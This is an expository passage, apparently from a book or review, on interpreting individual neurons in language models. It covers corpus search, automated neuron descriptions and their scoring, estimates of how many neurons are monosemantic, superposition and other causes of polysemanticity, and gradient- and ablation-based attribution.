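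A gated neuron's activation can also be strongly negative, so searching only for the maximum would miss part of its behavior. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) therefore collected the examples with the highest and lowest activations for each neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One neuron's highest activations came from text about eastern places, such as the eastern Sierra and breweries on the East Coast, and its lowest came from text about the Pacific Northwest. The neuron therefore seems to distinguish east from west, which the highest activations alone would not show. Optimizing text only for high activation has the same limitation, so it helps to search for the lowest activation too, by maximizing −a.

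### One unit, four datasets

Corpus search has a weakness that Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, discovered by accident. They had found clear patterns in the sentences that most activated many units, and the patterns disappeared when they tried a different collection of text. Unit 221 is an example:

| Dataset | Sentences that activate unit 221 most |
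|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | Questions about the meaning of songs |
| Passages from Wikipedia | Historical events, in sentences that begin with a date |
| Online novels | People taking an object out of a pocket or case |

Each list would have been convincing by itself. Across four datasets, the researchers counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per unit.

They traced the illusion to three causes. First, each dataset occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, so the strongest examples from different datasets come from different parts of that space. Second, neighboring sentences in the space tend to be similar, so the top ten often have something in common whatever the unit represents. Third, people are good at seeing patterns. Two annotators agreed that there was a pattern in 80% of the top-ten lists for units, 82% of those for random directions, and 14% of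 random sets of sentences. The top sentences therefore had more in common than chance would explain, but this was just as true for random directions as for units.

The units in this study were entries in the vector that BERT's last layer computes for a whole sentence. MLP neurons, which have a privileged basis, might compare better with random directions. But the dataset problem could affect any unit, because a narrow dataset can contain only some of the inputs that activate it.

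Bolukbasi and colleagues also found some meanings that held across datasets. For each unit and each of 915 common tokens, they checked whether the token became steadily more or less frequent as the unit's activation rose. This was true in all four datasets for 1.9% of the unit-token pairs. By chance, it would be true for 1.7% of pairs in a single dataset and almost none in all four. Patterns like this are hard to spot in a list of the sentences that activate a unit most, because a sentence usually involves several concepts.

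*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), published in November 2026 after Goodfire's two arguments for readable neurons, argues that an explanation is valuable when it predicts what a model does in unfamiliar situations, because unexpected and harmful behavior appears there. Neurons that look easy to interpret on ordinary text may be much harder to interpret elsewhere. The post proposes tests on patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself, nonsense, tokens known to cause strange behavior, system prompts, and attempts to get around safety training. It also suggests that an explanation should tell us more about the model's behavior than we could learn by reading the prompt.

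The post has no experiments, but the BERT results make the concern reasonable. Thompson and colleagues' neuron is slight evidence against it. The strange prompts the search found were mostly misspellings and crowded combinations of the phrases that excite the neuron in normal text, so an ordinary description would have covered them fairly well.

### Explaining, simulating and scoring

People can't read examples for hundreds of thousands of neurons. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, gave this job to GPT-4, which wrote a description for every neuron in GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019. Their method has three steps, which most later work has kept:

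1. **Explain.** The explainer model receives passages that strongly activate the neuron, with the activation on each token scaled to between 0 and 10. It writes a short description of what the neuron responds to.
2. **Simulate.** A second model, the simulator, receives only the description and some new text. For each token it predicts an activation from 0 to 10. If it gives equal probability to 8 and 10, the prediction is 9.
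3. **Score.** The score is the correlation between the predicted and the true activations. It is 1 if they rise and fall in exact proportion and about 0 if they are unrelated.

Suppose a neuron's true activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 8 and 2. With a precise description, a simulator might predict 0, 0, 10 and 0, which scores 0.97. With a vague description, it might predict 5, 0, 5 and 5, which scores 0.44. The vague description correctly predicts activation on the third token, where the neuron is most active, but loses points for also predicting it on the first, where there is none.

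Choi and colleagues adapted this method to describe all 458,752 MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They took examples from a million chatbot conversations as well as 10 billion tokens of web text, since a chat model may have neurons that respond only in conversation. An explainer wrote 25 candidate descriptions for each sign of each neuron, and a simulator trained for the task scored them on new text. For the positive sign of neuron 8,883 in layer 31, an earlier version of the explainer proposed several descriptions, including capitalized letters such as "A" and "B" (a score of 0.28), technical terms (0.01) and mentions of stability or reliability (0.08). A description of word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86. Several of the low-scoring descriptions sound plausible, so it helps to test descriptions before accepting one.

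The whole procedure costs about $0.046 per neuron, or roughly $21,000 for the model. The automated descriptions scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.55 for descriptions that people wrote for a sample of neurons. The higher score doesn't necessarily mean that the automated descriptions are more accurate, because the procedure selects descriptions that work well with a simulator, and people wrote theirs without that help.

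A description can score well even if it leaves out everything that activates the neuron moderately, because the researchers tested each description on the 20 passages with the strongest activations and only five random ones. Choi and colleagues noticed that the behavior they wanted to explain sometimes depended on these moderate activations.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) applied two stricter tests to the GPT-2 XL descriptions. The first checks whether a neuron activates on all text about the concept described and on no other text. The second checks whether changing the neuron's activation changes how the model handles that concept, as it should if the neuron represents it. Even the descriptions GPT-4 was most confident in had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect on how the model handled the concepts. A correlation score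 can't show whether a neuron has such an effect, because the score depends only on what activates the neuron.

### Several descriptions for one neuron

If a neuron responds to two unrelated things, a single description will either leave one out or become too vague to predict anything. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tries to avoid this by splitting the description before testing it. An explainer model first lists everything the texts that activate the neuron most strongly might have in common. A second model breaks this list into separate conditions, and a clustering algorithm groups conditions with similar meanings. For one neuron, the groups included expressions of cause and uses of prepositions. The method then refines a description for each group over about five rounds, using the description's score as feedback.

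The researchers ran the method on four layers of each of three models:

| Model | Average number of meanings per neuron | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.5 to 5.5 | 0.39 to 0.52 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.2 to 2.5 | 0.55 to 0.66 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.3 to 2.4 | 0.56 to 0.59 |

These numbers are hard to interpret as counts of unrelated meanings. The explainer is told to keep every plausible idea, so some groups may reflect its guesses rather than the neuron. The refinement step improves each group's wording but never merges or drops groups, even when a group's best description predicts little. A different clustering threshold would also give different totals. We can be more confident in the comparison between models, since the method was the same for all three, but we can't tell whether Llama's neurons are really more mixed or the explainer just writes longer lists for them.

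### The counts of 2023

Early work on language models made it seem unlikely that most neurons had a single meaning. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee, Nanda and others started with a feature and looked for neurons that represent it, rather than starting with a neuron. They trained sparse probes, simple classifiers that detect a feature from the activations of at most k neurons. If a probe with k = 1 works well, a single neuron is enough to detect the feature. They tested more than 100 features in seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In the early layers, many features required a combination of neurons, each of which also helped represent other features. In the middle layers, some features of the wider context, such as the language of a text, seemed to have dedicated neurons.

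This study found readable neurons, but its search started from chosen features, so it doesn't show what share of all neurons are readable. Two other studies from 2023 give figures for that share, and Cammarata cites both as background to his essay. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and others studied a small one-layer language model, mainly to show that features from a learned dictionary were easier to interpret than neurons. A rater scored neurons on a scale up to 14, and the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it.

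The other figure comes from the GPT-4 descriptions of GPT-2 XL, where about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable by the most generous measure, a score above 0.7 on a mixture of strongly activating and random text. A correlation of 0.7 means that the description accounts for about half of the variation in the neuron's activation (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). So about 1.7% of neurons had activations that could be predicted fairly well from one short description by a 2023 model. The rest could include neurons with several meanings, neurons with one meaning that GPT-4 failed to identify, and neurons whose meaning it identified but could not use to predict exact activations.

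### The counts of 2026

Cammarata, who started the project that produced the 1.7%, gives a very different estimate for a modern model. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two poles. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he and his colleagues estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related extensions, and another 7% have two related jobs. They did not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. They found similar results in other models, with up to trillions of parameters.

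Cammarata notes in a footnote that the 90% figure depends on the threshold for weak activations, the depth of the layer, and what counts as one thing. Lowering the threshold usually adds related topics. For example, the weak activations of a neuron for the Titanic include other voyages and steam engines. The tool also mistakenly reported unrelated jobs for this neuron, because it looked only at the preceding text and missed that the neuron was often active where the next word was "boat". In small samples that he examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when he considered strong activations. He included an overall figure mainly because early readers wanted one, and regards it as a rough indication.

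Tigges and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its neurons. For a given activation of a neuron, they traced which earlier neurons caused it and which later neurons used its output. They then grouped activations with similar causes and effects, rather than sorting the neuron's inputs by topic. Each group, called a mode, is meant to correspond to one computational role.

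In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) had developed a similar method for grouping the inputs that activate a feature of a transcoder (a network trained to imitate an MLP block using only a few active features at a time). For each input, they list the earlier features and attention heads that contributed most to the activation. The similarity of two inputs is the number of contributors they share, divided by the number that appear on either list. If one input has the contributors P, Q and R and another has Q, R and S, they share two of four, so their similarity is 0.5. A clustering algorithm then groups inputs with high similarities. Because the groups depend on which parts of the network activate the feature, the method can put passages about completely different subjects together and separate passages about the same subject.

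Tigges and colleagues found that most neurons have either a single mode or one mode that accounts for almost all of their causal effect. One neuron, for example, responds to Colorado and has a rare second mode for tornadoes. They concentrated on strong activations, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, because their ablations suggested that these have the largest effect on the model. They claim only that a neuron's important activations have a few roles that a short description can cover.

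Shone and Dunlap counted only the times a neuron's output contributes two unrelated concepts at once, and found this in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is compatible with much higher counts of meanings, since a neuron could respond to five unrelated subjects and still add only one concept at a time.

### Testing the new descriptions

Counting a neuron's modes requires deciding which examples belong together, but we can test a description of the neuron against new activations without making those decisions. Tigges and colleagues used research agents, which are language models that can run their own experiments, to write a description of each neuron in the study, and then tested the descriptions in several ways.

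In the detection test, a judge model used the description to predict whether a passage would activate the neuron. It was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random text. This is good evidence that the descriptions capture something real, but random text is an easy comparison. If 3% of the passages that strongly activate the Colorado neuron were about tornadoes, a judge who knew only about Colorado could still recognize the other 97%, and would raise few false alarms because random text rarely mentions Colorado. Testing whether the description is precise would require similar passages about Utah or blizzards.

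The simulation test is more demanding, because the predictions have to be good enough for the model to use. The researchers ablated a neuron, which made the language model's predictions worse, and then replaced its strong activations with values simulated from the description. This undid 73% of the damage that perfect simulation of those activations would have undone. For example, if ablation raised the model's loss by 0.010 and perfect simulation would lower it by 0.008, the simulated values would lower it by about 0.0058, or 58% of the original damage. The remaining damage would come from inaccurate predictions and from weaker activations that the simulation doesn't cover.

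The third test is a new form of activation maximization. Starting from the description, a language model wrote text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. The method uses no gradient, and the text is readable because a language model wrote it to fit a readable description. The result also rules out descriptions that merely sound right, since a wrong description would be unlikely to lead to activations that high.

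But the text may be as unusual as a generated image, because a writer can repeat and combine triggers in ways that ordinary text doesn't, as the phrase "i.e. for example" did for the neuron in Pythia-12B. A description can also pass this test by covering only the strongest trigger, even if the neuron has three others.

### What changed between the counts

Set side by side, the figures seem to show that neurons went from almost unreadable to almost completely readable in three years. But the studies counted different things:

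| Model and year of study | What the researchers counted | Who or what judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, 2021 | Patterns in the top ten sentences across four datasets | Annotators | 2.5 per unit |
| One-layer model, 2023 | Points on a 14-point scale | A rater | Median of 0 |
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | Neurons with a description that scores above 0.7 | GPT-4 | 1.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 2026 | Groups of conditions in a generated description | Language models and a clustering algorithm | 4.5 to 5.5 per neuron |
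| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Poles with one main job | Researchers with automated tools | About 90% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, 2026 | Groups of activations with similar causes and effects | Circuit tracing and clustering | One, or one dominant, for most neurons |

The model is the most obvious difference. Cammarata credits the improvement to both modern models and better tools, but his figures don't show how much each contributed. The descriptions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct offer a partial check, because Choi and colleagues scored this 2024 model in much the same way as the GPT-2 XL study. The average score of 0.61 is well above what would be expected if 98% of neurons were unreadable, but still below the 0.7 that counted as interpretable in 2023. Choi and colleagues also used a better explainer and simulator and kept the best of 25 descriptions, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the model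 either.

The number of meanings we count for a neuron can depend on the activation threshold. Above an activation of 5, Thompson and colleagues' neuron responds almost only to phrases about examples, but many unrelated prompts activate it more weakly. It therefore has one meaning if we count only strong activations and several if we count them all. The 2026 studies from Goodfire mostly consider strong activations, which is reasonable if the model hardly uses the weak ones. Choi and colleagues observed that weaker activations sometimes matter, which suggests that this assumption has to be checked for the particular behavior one wants to explain.

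The count also depends heavily on the rater. In the BERT study, six annotators looked at lists of sentences under the same instructions, and one reported 0.56 patterns per direction while another reported 1.6. A rater who gave a neuron a few minutes in 2023 may well disagree about it with a researcher in 2026 who has spent months studying neurons and can have agents run experiments. The extra effort can uncover a real meaning, as it did with "boat" and the Titanic neuron, but it also gives people more chances to see a connection where there is none.

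Finally, the studies use different units to count meanings. The neuron for eastern and western places has two meanings if we count topics, one if we count the distinction between them, and one for each pole if we count as Cammarata does. Counting poles instead of neurons also affects the total. If 90% of poles have one main meaning and a neuron's two poles are independent, both poles have one main meaning in 81% of neurons, and those two meanings may still differ. The 2023 models had simpler neurons whose activations were never far below zero, so each neuron had only one pole to count.

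For these reasons, the change from 1.7% to 90% doesn't measure how much neurons have improved. The better evidence in the newer work is that descriptions now predict activations well enough to detect them in new text and to repair much of the damage from an ablation. Applying the 2026 audit to GPT-2 XL would be the most direct way to separate changes in the neurons from changes in the tools and definitions. If most of that model's neurons had one main job, the tools and definitions would account for most of the change. inneratom-ai has announced a labeling study of the 90% claim but has not yet published it. Such a study would be most informative if it chose poles at random, drew text from the whole range of activations, and mixed in random directions without telling the raters which were which.

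## Why one neuron can carry several concepts

Some neurons have more than one meaning however meanings are counted, and researchers disagree about why. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons, so some neurons must carry several features. If this is right, listing what each neuron responds to will never show which features the network represents. But training can also produce polysemantic neurons for reasons unrelated to a shortage of neurons, and in some of those cases the neuron would still be a good unit to study.

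### A toy model

A space with m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles to one another, but for far more if the angles only have to be close to 90 degrees. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested whether training would lead a network to use these extra directions. They made artificial data, so they knew in advance what the features were. Each input x is a list of n features, and each feature is zero with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network has to compress the list into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then recover it:

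h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of W is the direction w_i that represents feature i. Multiplying by Wᵀ takes the dot product of h with each of these directions, and b is a list of adjustable constants. Training minimizes the weighted loss

L = Σ I_i (x_i − x′_i)², summed over all features and inputs

where I_i is the importance of feature i.

In one experiment, a network had to represent 20 features in 5 dimensions, and each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before. When all the features were present all the time, the network represented the five most important and dropped the rest. As the features became rarer, it represented more of them, at angles other than 90 degrees. The less important features were the first to share dimensions, in pairs that pointed in opposite directions. The same network without the final ReLU never represented more than five features, however rare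 they were.

### Three features in two neurons

A smaller case shows why rarity matters. Suppose that a layer has two neurons and has to store three features, A, B and C, each of which is either absent (0) or present (1). The three directions are 120 degrees apart:

| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

The dot product of any two of them is −0.5. With b set to zero, the network recovers the features as follows:

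| Present | Activations h | Dot products with A, B, C | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The network recovers a single feature exactly because the ReLU removes the negative interference. When two features are present, it recovers each at half strength. When all three are present, they cancel. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that no decoder could distinguish this input from an empty one.

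These errors occur only when two or more features are present at once. If the features are independent and each is present in 5% of inputs, that happens in about 0.7% of inputs, compared with half of inputs if each is present 50% of the time. The expected squared error of this code is 1.5p² + 1.5p³, where p is the probability that each feature is present. The network could instead give A and B a neuron each and always guess the average for C, with an expected error of p(1 − p). At 5%, sharing the neurons gives an error of 0.004, while dropping C gives 0.048, about twelve times as much. At 50%, dropping C is better, with an error of 0.25 compared with 0.56 for sharing. The two errors are equal when p is one third, and sharing is better below that.

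At 5%, sharing is still better unless C is less than about 6% as important as A and B. At 20%, the cutoff rises to about 35%.

Both neurons in this code are polysemantic. A raises neuron 1's activation, and B and C lower it. B raises neuron 2's activation, C lowers it, and A has no effect. Activation maximization would return A for neuron 1 and B for neuron 2. A researcher who relied on it would see two neurons that appear monosemantic and would miss C, which shows up only in a search for the lowest activations.

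Rotating the three directions by 90 degrees moves A to (0, 1), B to (−0.87, −0.5) and C to (0.87, −0.5). Neuron 1 now responds most strongly to C and neuron 2 to A, and B is now the feature that is neither neuron's strongest input. Each neuron's "meaning" has changed, but the layer still stores the same information. The dot products between features are unchanged, so the network recovers exactly what it did before. Elhage and colleagues state the general result that replacing W with OW for any rotation O gives an identical model, because (OW)ᵀ(OW) = WᵀW.

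This freedom exists only because the toy model applies no nonlinearity to h. With a ReLU on h, C would produce the activations 0, 0 and disappear. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained a second version with h = ReLU(Wx), ten features and five neurons, in which features lined up with neurons much more. When features were common, many neurons represented just one. As features became rarer, more neurons represented several, and both kinds of neuron could exist in the same network. This mixture resembles what people find in real networks, although the researchers thought it very unclear how much of the result would carry over.

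Superposition can also make a network easier to attack, which can be tested. In the three-feature code, adding a little B and C lowers the reading for A, so an adversary can change that reading without changing A itself. In the toy models, vulnerability to such attacks more than tripled as superposition formed. Elhage and colleagues suggest that networks trained to resist attacks might therefore be easier to interpret. The finding that the robust ResNet-50's generated images helped people more fits this suggestion, but a simpler explanation could also be that those images contain less fine noise.

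### Which features share

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treat the space in a layer as a budget. They define the capacity of a feature, the fraction of a dimension it takes up, as

C_i = (w_i · w_i)² / Σ (w_i · w_j)², summed over all features j, including i

Each feature in the 120-degree code has a capacity of 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25), or two thirds, and the three capacities add up to 2, the number of neurons. A feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1, and a dropped feature has a capacity of 0. The total can't exceed the number of dimensions, so the loss is lowest when capacity goes to the features where it reduces the loss most.

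Scherlis and colleagues solved this problem exactly for a network that has to compute a weighted sum of squared features. The solution depends on the features' kurtosis k, which is high when a feature is usually near its average and occasionally far from it. If a feature is zero except with probability p, when it is equally likely to be a fixed positive number or its negative, then k = 1/p. When k is above 3, a feature gets a full dimension if its importance is above a cutoff λ, which depends on the number of neurons available. It gets part of a dimension if its importance is between 2λ/(k − 1) and λ, and nothing if its importance is lower. At p = 5%, k is 20, and features share dimensions if their importance is between about 0.11λ and λ. At p = 50%, k is 2, and no features share dimensions.

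This account is a more detailed version of the superposition hypothesis. If it is right, the most important features should have dimensions of their own, and mixtures should consist of moderately important ones. But a dimension needn't be a single neuron. Capacity stays the same under rotation, so a feature with a capacity of 1 can still involve every neuron in the layer.

### Storing features and computing with them

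The toy model mainly stores features, whereas MLP neurons mostly compute new ones, so a language model might use superposition for one task and not the other. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream of a well-trained model, but not in the neurons. Linsefors argues that superposition everywhere would create too much noise, that correcting the errors would probably not be worthwhile, and that the residual stream needs compression much more. Linsefors also notes that a method for splitting a model's weights into components found fewer active components in the MLP blocks than there are neurons.

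In Qwen3-8B, the MLP neurons far outnumber the dimensions of the residual stream they add to, so their output vectors have to overlap even if every neuron responds to only one thing. Superposition in the residual stream is therefore not evidence that neurons are polysemantic.

Theory doesn't rule out superposition in the neurons. According to Shi and colleagues, the number of rare features that a layer of m neurons can store grows exponentially with m. A network with a fixed number of layers and limited precision can compute far fewer. If it has to produce any chosen list of new features of the form "P and Q are both present", it can compute at most about m²/log m of them, which is still more than one per neuron.

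Shi and colleagues review experiments that give mixed evidence on whether training finds such solutions. Braun and others trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 rare features. It did better than a network that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest, which suggested that its neurons were computing in superposition. Bhagat and others then traced the advantage to an unintended linear term in the task, and it vanished when they removed the term. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained on the corrected task. With squared error, the network handled half the features and ignored the rest. With the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large errors more heavily, each feature used five to seven neurons and each neuron helped compute ten to twelve features. So whether features share neurons can depend on the loss. Language models are trained with neither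 of these losses, so we can't tell from these experiments which case they resemble.

Shone and Dunlap provide more direct evidence, as they rarely saw a neuron add two unrelated concepts at once. Such additions should be common if MLP neurons work like the 120-degree code, where neuron 1 affects the scores for A, B and C whenever it is active. Their rarity supports Linsefors, although weak interference spread over many concepts might not register as a second concept.

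### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes between the two terms. Polysemanticity is something researchers observe in neurons, and superposition is one of several possible causes.

The simplest explanation is that features are at right angles to each other but not aligned with the neurons, as in the distributed code for cats, cars, snow and bridges. That code has four concepts and four neurons, so rotating the axes would give each concept its own axis. No rotation could do this for the 120-degree code, which has three features and only two axes. Rotation is unlikely to fully explain why neurons in MLP layers carry several concepts, because these layers have a privileged basis.

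A neuron could also carry several concepts with a nonlinear code, in which different activation levels represent different concepts. This differs from the codes described so far, where a concept is a direction and a larger activation means more of the same concept. For example, a neuron could have an activation of 1 for a cat and 2 for a car. A later layer could detect the cat with ReLU(h) − 2ReLU(h − 1) + ReLU(h − 2), which is 1 when h is 1 and 0 when h is 0 or 2. It could detect the car with ReLU(h − 1). The neuron carries both concepts on its own, but it can no longer represent a faint car, because the activation would match that of a cat. If real neurons work like this, moderate and strong activations should have different meanings, and later layers should treat them differently.

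*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) questions the assumption that each feature is a single direction, and *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) gives evidence against relying on it. Hewitt trained one steering vector that made a language model do a different task when added at each of four strengths. Hewitt also trained pairs of vectors that each steered toward one task but, when added together, steered toward an unrelated one. These results show that a language model can respond to the same direction in very different ways. But Hewitt optimized the vectors to have this effect, so the results don't show that the model's own neurons ordinarily encode concepts this way.

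A neuron may also respond to two things because the network needs a combination of them. One way to multiply x and y is to use the identity

xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4

If x is 3 and y is 2, this gives 25/4 − 1/4 = 6. A network can approximate the two squares with ReLU neurons, some of which respond to x + y. A researcher who varied x and y separately would find that these neurons respond to both, and might call them polysemantic. But the network has only two features to represent, and the next step of the calculation uses their sum.

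Mixtures can also arise by chance. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte and colleagues studied networks with enough neurons for every feature to have its own. Because the initial weights are random, two unrelated features may start out most strongly associated with the same neuron. Training then strengthens both associations, and regularization or noise can keep them in place. With n features and m neurons, each of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features has a 1/m chance of starting on the same neuron. For 256 features, widening the layer from 256 to 4,096 neurons reduces the expected number of such pairs from about 128 to about 8, although training may separate some of them.

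*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes the hypothesis that dropout, a form of training noise that switches off random neurons, encourages a network to spread each feature over several neurons as a safeguard. A neuron that holds spare copies of several features will look polysemantic. If so, removing a single neuron should do little damage, because other neurons still hold copies of its features.

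### Recursive generalization

Cammarata thinks that most remaining polysemanticity has another cause, which he calls recursive generalization. In his account, a neuron comes to respond to related things during training, and then to things related to those. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The first and last look as unrelated as the yellow flowers and broccoli in the earlier InceptionV1 example. Cammarata traces the idea to a little-noticed part of the 2021 article on CLIP's multimodal neurons, written before he had watched neurons develop over training. He has since followed the neurons that were hardest to interpret in his retrained copy of the original InceptionV1, and reports that they too expanded to related concepts.

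On this account, we can learn something about how the network generalizes from which things share a neuron. Cammarata contrasts this with superposition, but he goes a little too far when he says the grouping there is almost uninformative because many others would have worked nearly as well. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, features that often occurred together tended to be represented in directions at right angles, while features that rarely occurred together were more likely to share a dimension. So we should expect a pattern under superposition too, but one based on when features occur rather than on what they mean.

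"Diy" and "do it yourself" fit both patterns, since they are related in meaning but rarely occur at the same place in a text. The patterns differ in how later layers use the neuron's activation. If the neuron represents the two phrases as versions of one idea, later layers may not need to distinguish them. If it stores two unrelated features in superposition, later layers need the activations of other neurons to separate them.

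The weakness of recursive generalization is its flexibility, since a person could probably find a path from lipstick to wild boars given enough intermediate steps. Watching the steps appear during training is much better evidence than inventing them afterward, especially if researchers use an early version of the network to predict the next offshoot. As a control, researchers could combine examples from two different neurons and ask people to find a path through them. If people succeed as often as they do with examples from a single neuron, a plausible path is little evidence that the neuron developed that way.

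### The car circuit

The best-known example of superposition in a real network is a circuit in InceptionV1 that Olah and Cammarata found in 2019 and published in *Zoom In*. One layer has a neuron for cars, which seemed to connect to many polysemantic neurons in the next layer, including several that looked like dog detectors. Olah and Cammarata concluded that the network was storing the car feature across the dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it.

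Suppose a network has four dog neurons. A dog sets one of them to 1 and leaves the others at 0, while a car sets all four to 0.5. A later neuron could add the four activations, subtract 1 and apply a ReLU, which would give 1 for a car and 0 for a dog. The car feature would then be in superposition with the dog features, and the network would be using it. But without a later neuron like this one, we know only that cars partly excite dog neurons.

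Cammarata now says that "nothing reads that combination". He thinks the connections from the car neuron are an example of ordinary generalization and composition. He also says this was the only such circuit he ever saw and that, to his knowledge, nobody has published a second one of the right kind.

Researchers could detect cars by adding up the four activations in the example even if the network never does, so their ability to recover the car from the dog neurons doesn't settle whether the network uses that information. Shi and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a linear readout from a suitable layer with random weights can detect, for every pair of input features, whether both are present. The layer hasn't been trained, so it can't have learned any of these combinations for later use.

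If Cammarata is right, the field has lost its standard example of superposition in a real network and can no longer use it to argue that other polysemantic neurons are also due to superposition. Cammarata was one of the discoverers, so this rejection of the original interpretation should be taken seriously, but it isn't independent confirmation. Others can test the claim by looking for a later neuron that recovers the car, since the network is widely available.

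The correction doesn't apply to the toy models, where researchers know the features and can see that the network recovers more of them than it has dimensions. It also doesn't rule out superposition in a language model's residual stream, a component InceptionV1 lacks. Within InceptionV1, *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) provides another kind of evidence, reporting that sparse autoencoders could split some polysemantic neurons into parts closer to a single meaning. However, an autoencoder might also separate the offshoots of a neuron that had grown by recursive generalization, and the same question about use applies to any parts it finds.

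Cammarata found the last layer of his improved InceptionV1 readable without adding neurons. This is a stronger challenge to superposition than the car circuit. If the same number of neurons was enough to separate the concepts, a shortage of neurons can't by itself explain why the original network mixed them. But the new architecture may also have changed which features the network represents, so it would help to measure the features in both versions.

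### Telling the explanations apart

A list of what excites a neuron fits nearly all of these explanations. The table gives further observations that would support each one.

| Explanation | What tends to share a neuron | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Superposition | Features that rarely occur together | Later layers separately use more features than the layer has neurons |
| Rotated features | No particular pattern | Some rotation of the layer gives every feature its own axis |
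| Nonlinear code | No particular pattern | Later layers treat weak and strong activations as different concepts |
| Composition | Inputs to the same calculation | Later layers use the mixture itself |
| Chance | Features that began on the same neuron | New initial weights produce different mixtures, even with neurons to spare |
| Redundancy | Spare copies of several features | Removing dropout or other noise during training reduces the mixing |
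| Recursive generalization | Things connected by a chain of related meanings | The links appear one after another during training |

Superposition and recursive generalization are currently the main competing explanations, and the most direct way to compare them is to trace a neuron's effects on later layers. When a neuron responds to two apparently unrelated things, researchers can find the later neurons that its output affects. If some of these respond to only one of the two things, and lose this selectivity when researchers disturb the other neurons thought to encode the features jointly, the network is separating features that share a neuron. If the later neurons respond to both things in the same way, the two things play a single role in the network. Tigges and colleagues already trace later neurons when they sort a neuron's activations into modes.

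Retraining the network from new initial weights would help to identify mixtures that arose by chance, because the same pair of features should hardly ever recur. Superposition and recursive generalization should both reproduce some of the same groupings, because the training data determine which features occur together and which are related. Shi and colleagues note that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes to polysemanticity in a trained model, and more than one may affect the same neuron.

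## Measuring what one neuron adds to an output

When a model answers "Austin", thousands of neurons are active to some degree. Some raise the score for "Austin", some lower it, and many affect something else, such as the punctuation that follows. A neuron's attribution measures its contribution to this particular answer. Researchers calculate attribution in several ways, which can give very different values for the same neuron.

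### Gradients and ablation

Write y for the output of interest, such as the score for "Austin", and h_i for the activation of neuron i on the prompt. The cheapest attribution multiplies the activation by the gradient:

gradient × activation = h_i × ∂y/∂h_i

The product estimates how much y would fall if the activation went to zero. One forward pass and one backward pass give this score for every neuron. *do we need sparsity afterall*, a small project on the model Gemma-2-2B, used the score to choose which neurons to study. Some high-scoring neurons looked polysemantic on a single prompt but became easier to interpret when the project compared their activations across slightly different prompts.

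The estimate is exact only if y changes linearly with h. Suppose y = min(1, h) and h is 2. A small change in h has no effect on y, so the gradient and the score are both zero, although removing the neuron would lower y from 1 to 0.

Sundararajan and others proposed integrated gradients in 2017, which solve this problem by averaging the gradient over the whole way from a baseline h′ to the actual activations h:

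IG_i = (h_i − h′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂y/∂h_i dα, with the gradient taken at h′ + α(h − h′)

In the example, with a baseline of zero, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average is 0.5, and multiplying by 2 gives the correct answer of 1. In practice, researchers average over a limited number of steps, and 20 steps require 20 forward and 20 backward passes. If all the neurons of a layer move together while everything else that enters the later layers stays fixed, their scores add up to the total change in the output, y(h) − y(h′).

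Ablation measures the effect of removing a neuron instead of estimating it:

zero ablation = y(h) − y(h with h_i replaced by 0)

mean ablation = y(h) − y(h with h_i replaced by its average m_i)

Ablation requires a separate run of the model for each neuron, so ablating every MLP neuron in Qwen3-8B one at a time takes 442,368 runs for a single prompt. Ablating every pair would take about 98 billion. *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2023) notes that, because these methods require so much computation, researchers usually apply gradient and causal methods to whole hidden states rather than to neurons.

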